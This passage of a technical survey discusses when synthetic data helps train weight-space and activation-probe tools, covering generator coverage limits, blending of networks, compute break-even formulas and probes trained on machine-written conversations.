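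A classifier trained on generated samples may also fail in regions of the real data that the generator misses. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) analyse classifiers trained on generated examples with correct labels. If the generator covers the whole real distribution and doesn't make any part of it far too rare, the usual guarantees still hold. If it misses a region, even unlimited samples can't rule out a classifier that is almost always wrong there. Odunlami and colleagues deliberately built such a classifier for images, with an error rate of at most 0.5% on generated images and as high as 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary classifiers did much better, and their error rates on generated and real images tended to rise and fall together.

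The generator of GPT-2 weights misses almost all real networks in this strict sense. Its samples all lie in a flat, 50-dimensional slice of a space with millions of dimensions, and a newly trained network would almost certainly lie outside that slice. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that the classifier's output changes only gradually and that most real examples lie close to generated ones. A tool trained on generated GPT-2 models would have to rely on similar assumptions.

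*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) shows that artificial activations can differ detectably from real ones even when their mean and covariance match. The researchers drew vectors from a Gaussian fitted to real activations and passed them through later layers of three language models. Real activations generally grew longer, while the artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer for each model, this difference alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997. GLP's samples should be tested the same way, but the researchers didn't try a learned generator.

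### What a generator can still add

The inequality limits the information in the samples, but a tool trained on the n networks alone may not extract all the information in them. A generator can help by filling the gaps between these networks, if its assumption about how networks vary is good.

A generator can also supply networks for training conditions that nobody has run. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes generators that take measured properties, such as the curvature of the loss, and return weights to match. The requested properties then serve as labels for each sample, but the labels are correct only if the generated weights have those properties. The GPT-2 generator of Biggs and colleagues responds to the training mixture only about 54% as strongly as real training does. If a tool learned to estimate the share of one kind of text from that weaker response,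 it would estimate a real share of 40% as about 74%.

Storing a generator instead of activations could save space. At two bytes per number, a billion Llama8B activations take about 8.2 terabytes, while GLP takes about 7 gigabytes. But Llama8B takes only about 16 gigabytes and can reproduce the real activations from the original text. GLP would save more if the text were private and its owner could share only the generator. Weight generators may save little or nothing. The GPT-2 decoder needs the mean and 50 directions, each the size of a full network, so it takes about half the space of the 100 original networks.

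### Training on blended networks

No published experiment seems to have compared one of these tools trained on a learned generator's samples with the same tool trained on real data. The closest test, in *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2024), used simple blends instead of a learned generator's samples. The paper studied networks that each store one image or 3D shape, and used a classifier to identify the object from the network's weights.

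The researchers created extra training examples by blending two networks and their labels:

new weights = λ × weights A + (1 − λ) × weights B

If network A stores a chair, network B stores a table, and λ is 0.7, the mixed network is labeled 70% chair and 30% table. In the main version, the two networks were aligned before mixing. Five or ten real networks per object were also trained from different random starts. The table gives the accuracy of two weight-reading designs that respect permutation symmetry, DWS and a graph network.

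| Stored objects | Weight reader | One network per object | One, plus blends | Ten per object (five for photographs) | Ten or five, plus blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | DWS | 16.2% | 27.4% | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| | Graph network | 8.8% | 26.9% | 34.5% | 42.8% |
| Clothing images | DWS | 68.3% | 75.7% | 76.0% | 79.4% |
| | Graph network | 68.8% | 78.8% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Colour photographs | DWS | 39.4% | 42.8% | 40.6% | 43.4% |
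| | Graph network | 38.1% | 46.6% | 46.5% | 48.5% |

On 3D shapes, blending gave 70% to 80% of the gain from training on ten times as many real networks, and on clothing it gave over 90%. On photographs, it matched or beat training on five times as many. Blending also took very little computation. However, the extra real networks stored the same objects as the original ones, and the blends supplemented the real networks rather than replacing them.

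The blends may help for some reason other than resembling real networks. Blends of unaligned networks usually work badly, yet training on them still raised DWS's accuracy on 3D shapes from 16.2% to 27.0%. Shamsian and colleagues suspect that their alignment was imperfect. Another possibility is that blending mainly discourages overfitting, partly by softening the labels. A learned generator would have to beat this simple method to be worth the extra effort.

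Kabra and colleagues also used artificial weights, but to teach a language model arithmetic. The model first learned to multiply random matrices and vectors, and later to simulate small transformers. At the start of the final stage, it was already 88% to 93% accurate on real transformers it had not seen. Random numbers are enough to learn multiplication, but they contain no information about what trained networks are like. Starting the backdoor detector from this simulator lowered its AUC from 0.81 to 0.73.

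### When sampling saves money

Let c be the cost of training one real network, n the number already in the generator's training data, and G the cost of training the generator. A tool needs N networks in total. Training them all costs Nc. Training n of them and sampling the rest costs nc + G, if sampling is free. Sampling is cheaper only when

N > n + G/c

and only if the samples count as new.

Suppose c is 2 GPU-hours, n is 1,000 and G is 500 GPU-hours. The break-even point is then 1,000 + 500/2 = 1,250 networks. Producing 5,000 networks for a tool would take 10,000 GPU-hours if all of them were real and 2,500 with the generator.

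Now suppose each sample costs s to produce and check, and is worth only a fraction q of a real network. The rule becomes

N > n + G / (c − s/q)

provided s/q is less than c. With s at 0.05 GPU-hours and q at 0.1, the break-even point rises to about 1,333. With q at 0.02, s/q is 2.5, more than the cost of a real network, so sampling never pays. A fixed q is also generous, because by the information argument further samples eventually add nothing. For the generators that mostly copied their training networks, q would be close to zero from the start.

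Training the generator for the GPT-2 zoo takes so little computation that sampling becomes more efficient than training real networks at just over 100 networks. The choice between generated and real networks therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the samples. Perplexity errors of 4% to 5% might be small enough for a tool that detects large differences in training text, but not for one that must detect small differences.

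### Real activations cost less than generated ones

Computing one real activation at the middle of Llama8B takes about 8 × 10⁹ operations. Sampling one from the GLP of Luo and colleagues, with 3.4 billion parameters and 20 steps, takes

20 × 2 × 3.4 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations,

or 17 times as many. In the break-even rule, s is larger than c, so no number of samples is enough to save money. Even a single step, which gives little more than the average activation, would take 85% as much computation as a real one. Training the generator took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough to collect another 2.5 billion real activations.

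The trained generator is therefore more useful than its samples, because it can correct a steered activation or provide meta-neurons. A larger set of real activations can't do either by itself.

### Synthetic text, real activations

When the right kind of text is scarce, researchers can have a language model write it and then run it through the network under study. The activations are real even though the text is artificial. The information argument doesn't apply in the same way, because each new text produces a new measurement of the network. The text also comes with a label, since the language model was prompted for a particular kind of example.

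In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how many synthetic texts a probe needs. Four language models wrote conversations for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations, mostly using activations from Gemma 3 27B, and tested them on 14 other sets of conversations.

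The table shows results for prompts that described the kinds of conversation used in the tests. Gains level off when doubling the data adds no more than 0.01 to the AUC. The last two columns show how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on other kinds involving the same concept.

| Concept | Conversations until gains level off | Conversations of the same kind for half the gain | AUC on other kinds, synthetic text | AUC on other kinds, real text |
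|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 110–170 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 110–350 for three of the four writers | 7 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction followed | 350 or more | 11 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A probe learns any one kind of conversation from very few examples. A probe for instruction following needs more data because the ways a reply can fail to follow instructions have little in common. Training on unjustified refusals, for example, does little to help the probe recognize a reply that contradicts a supplied document, so extra examples of one kind can't make up for having none of another.

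Synthetic text can therefore leave gaps too. When the writers received only a definition of the concept and one pair of contrasting examples, the instruction probes reached an average AUC of 0.71 with 590 conversations. Probes trained on conversations from the test distributions reached 0.98. Checkervarty suggests listing the kinds of conversation a concept covers, generating some of each, and testing a probe trained on one kind on the others. If the probe does poorly on the others, the training set needs examples of every kind.
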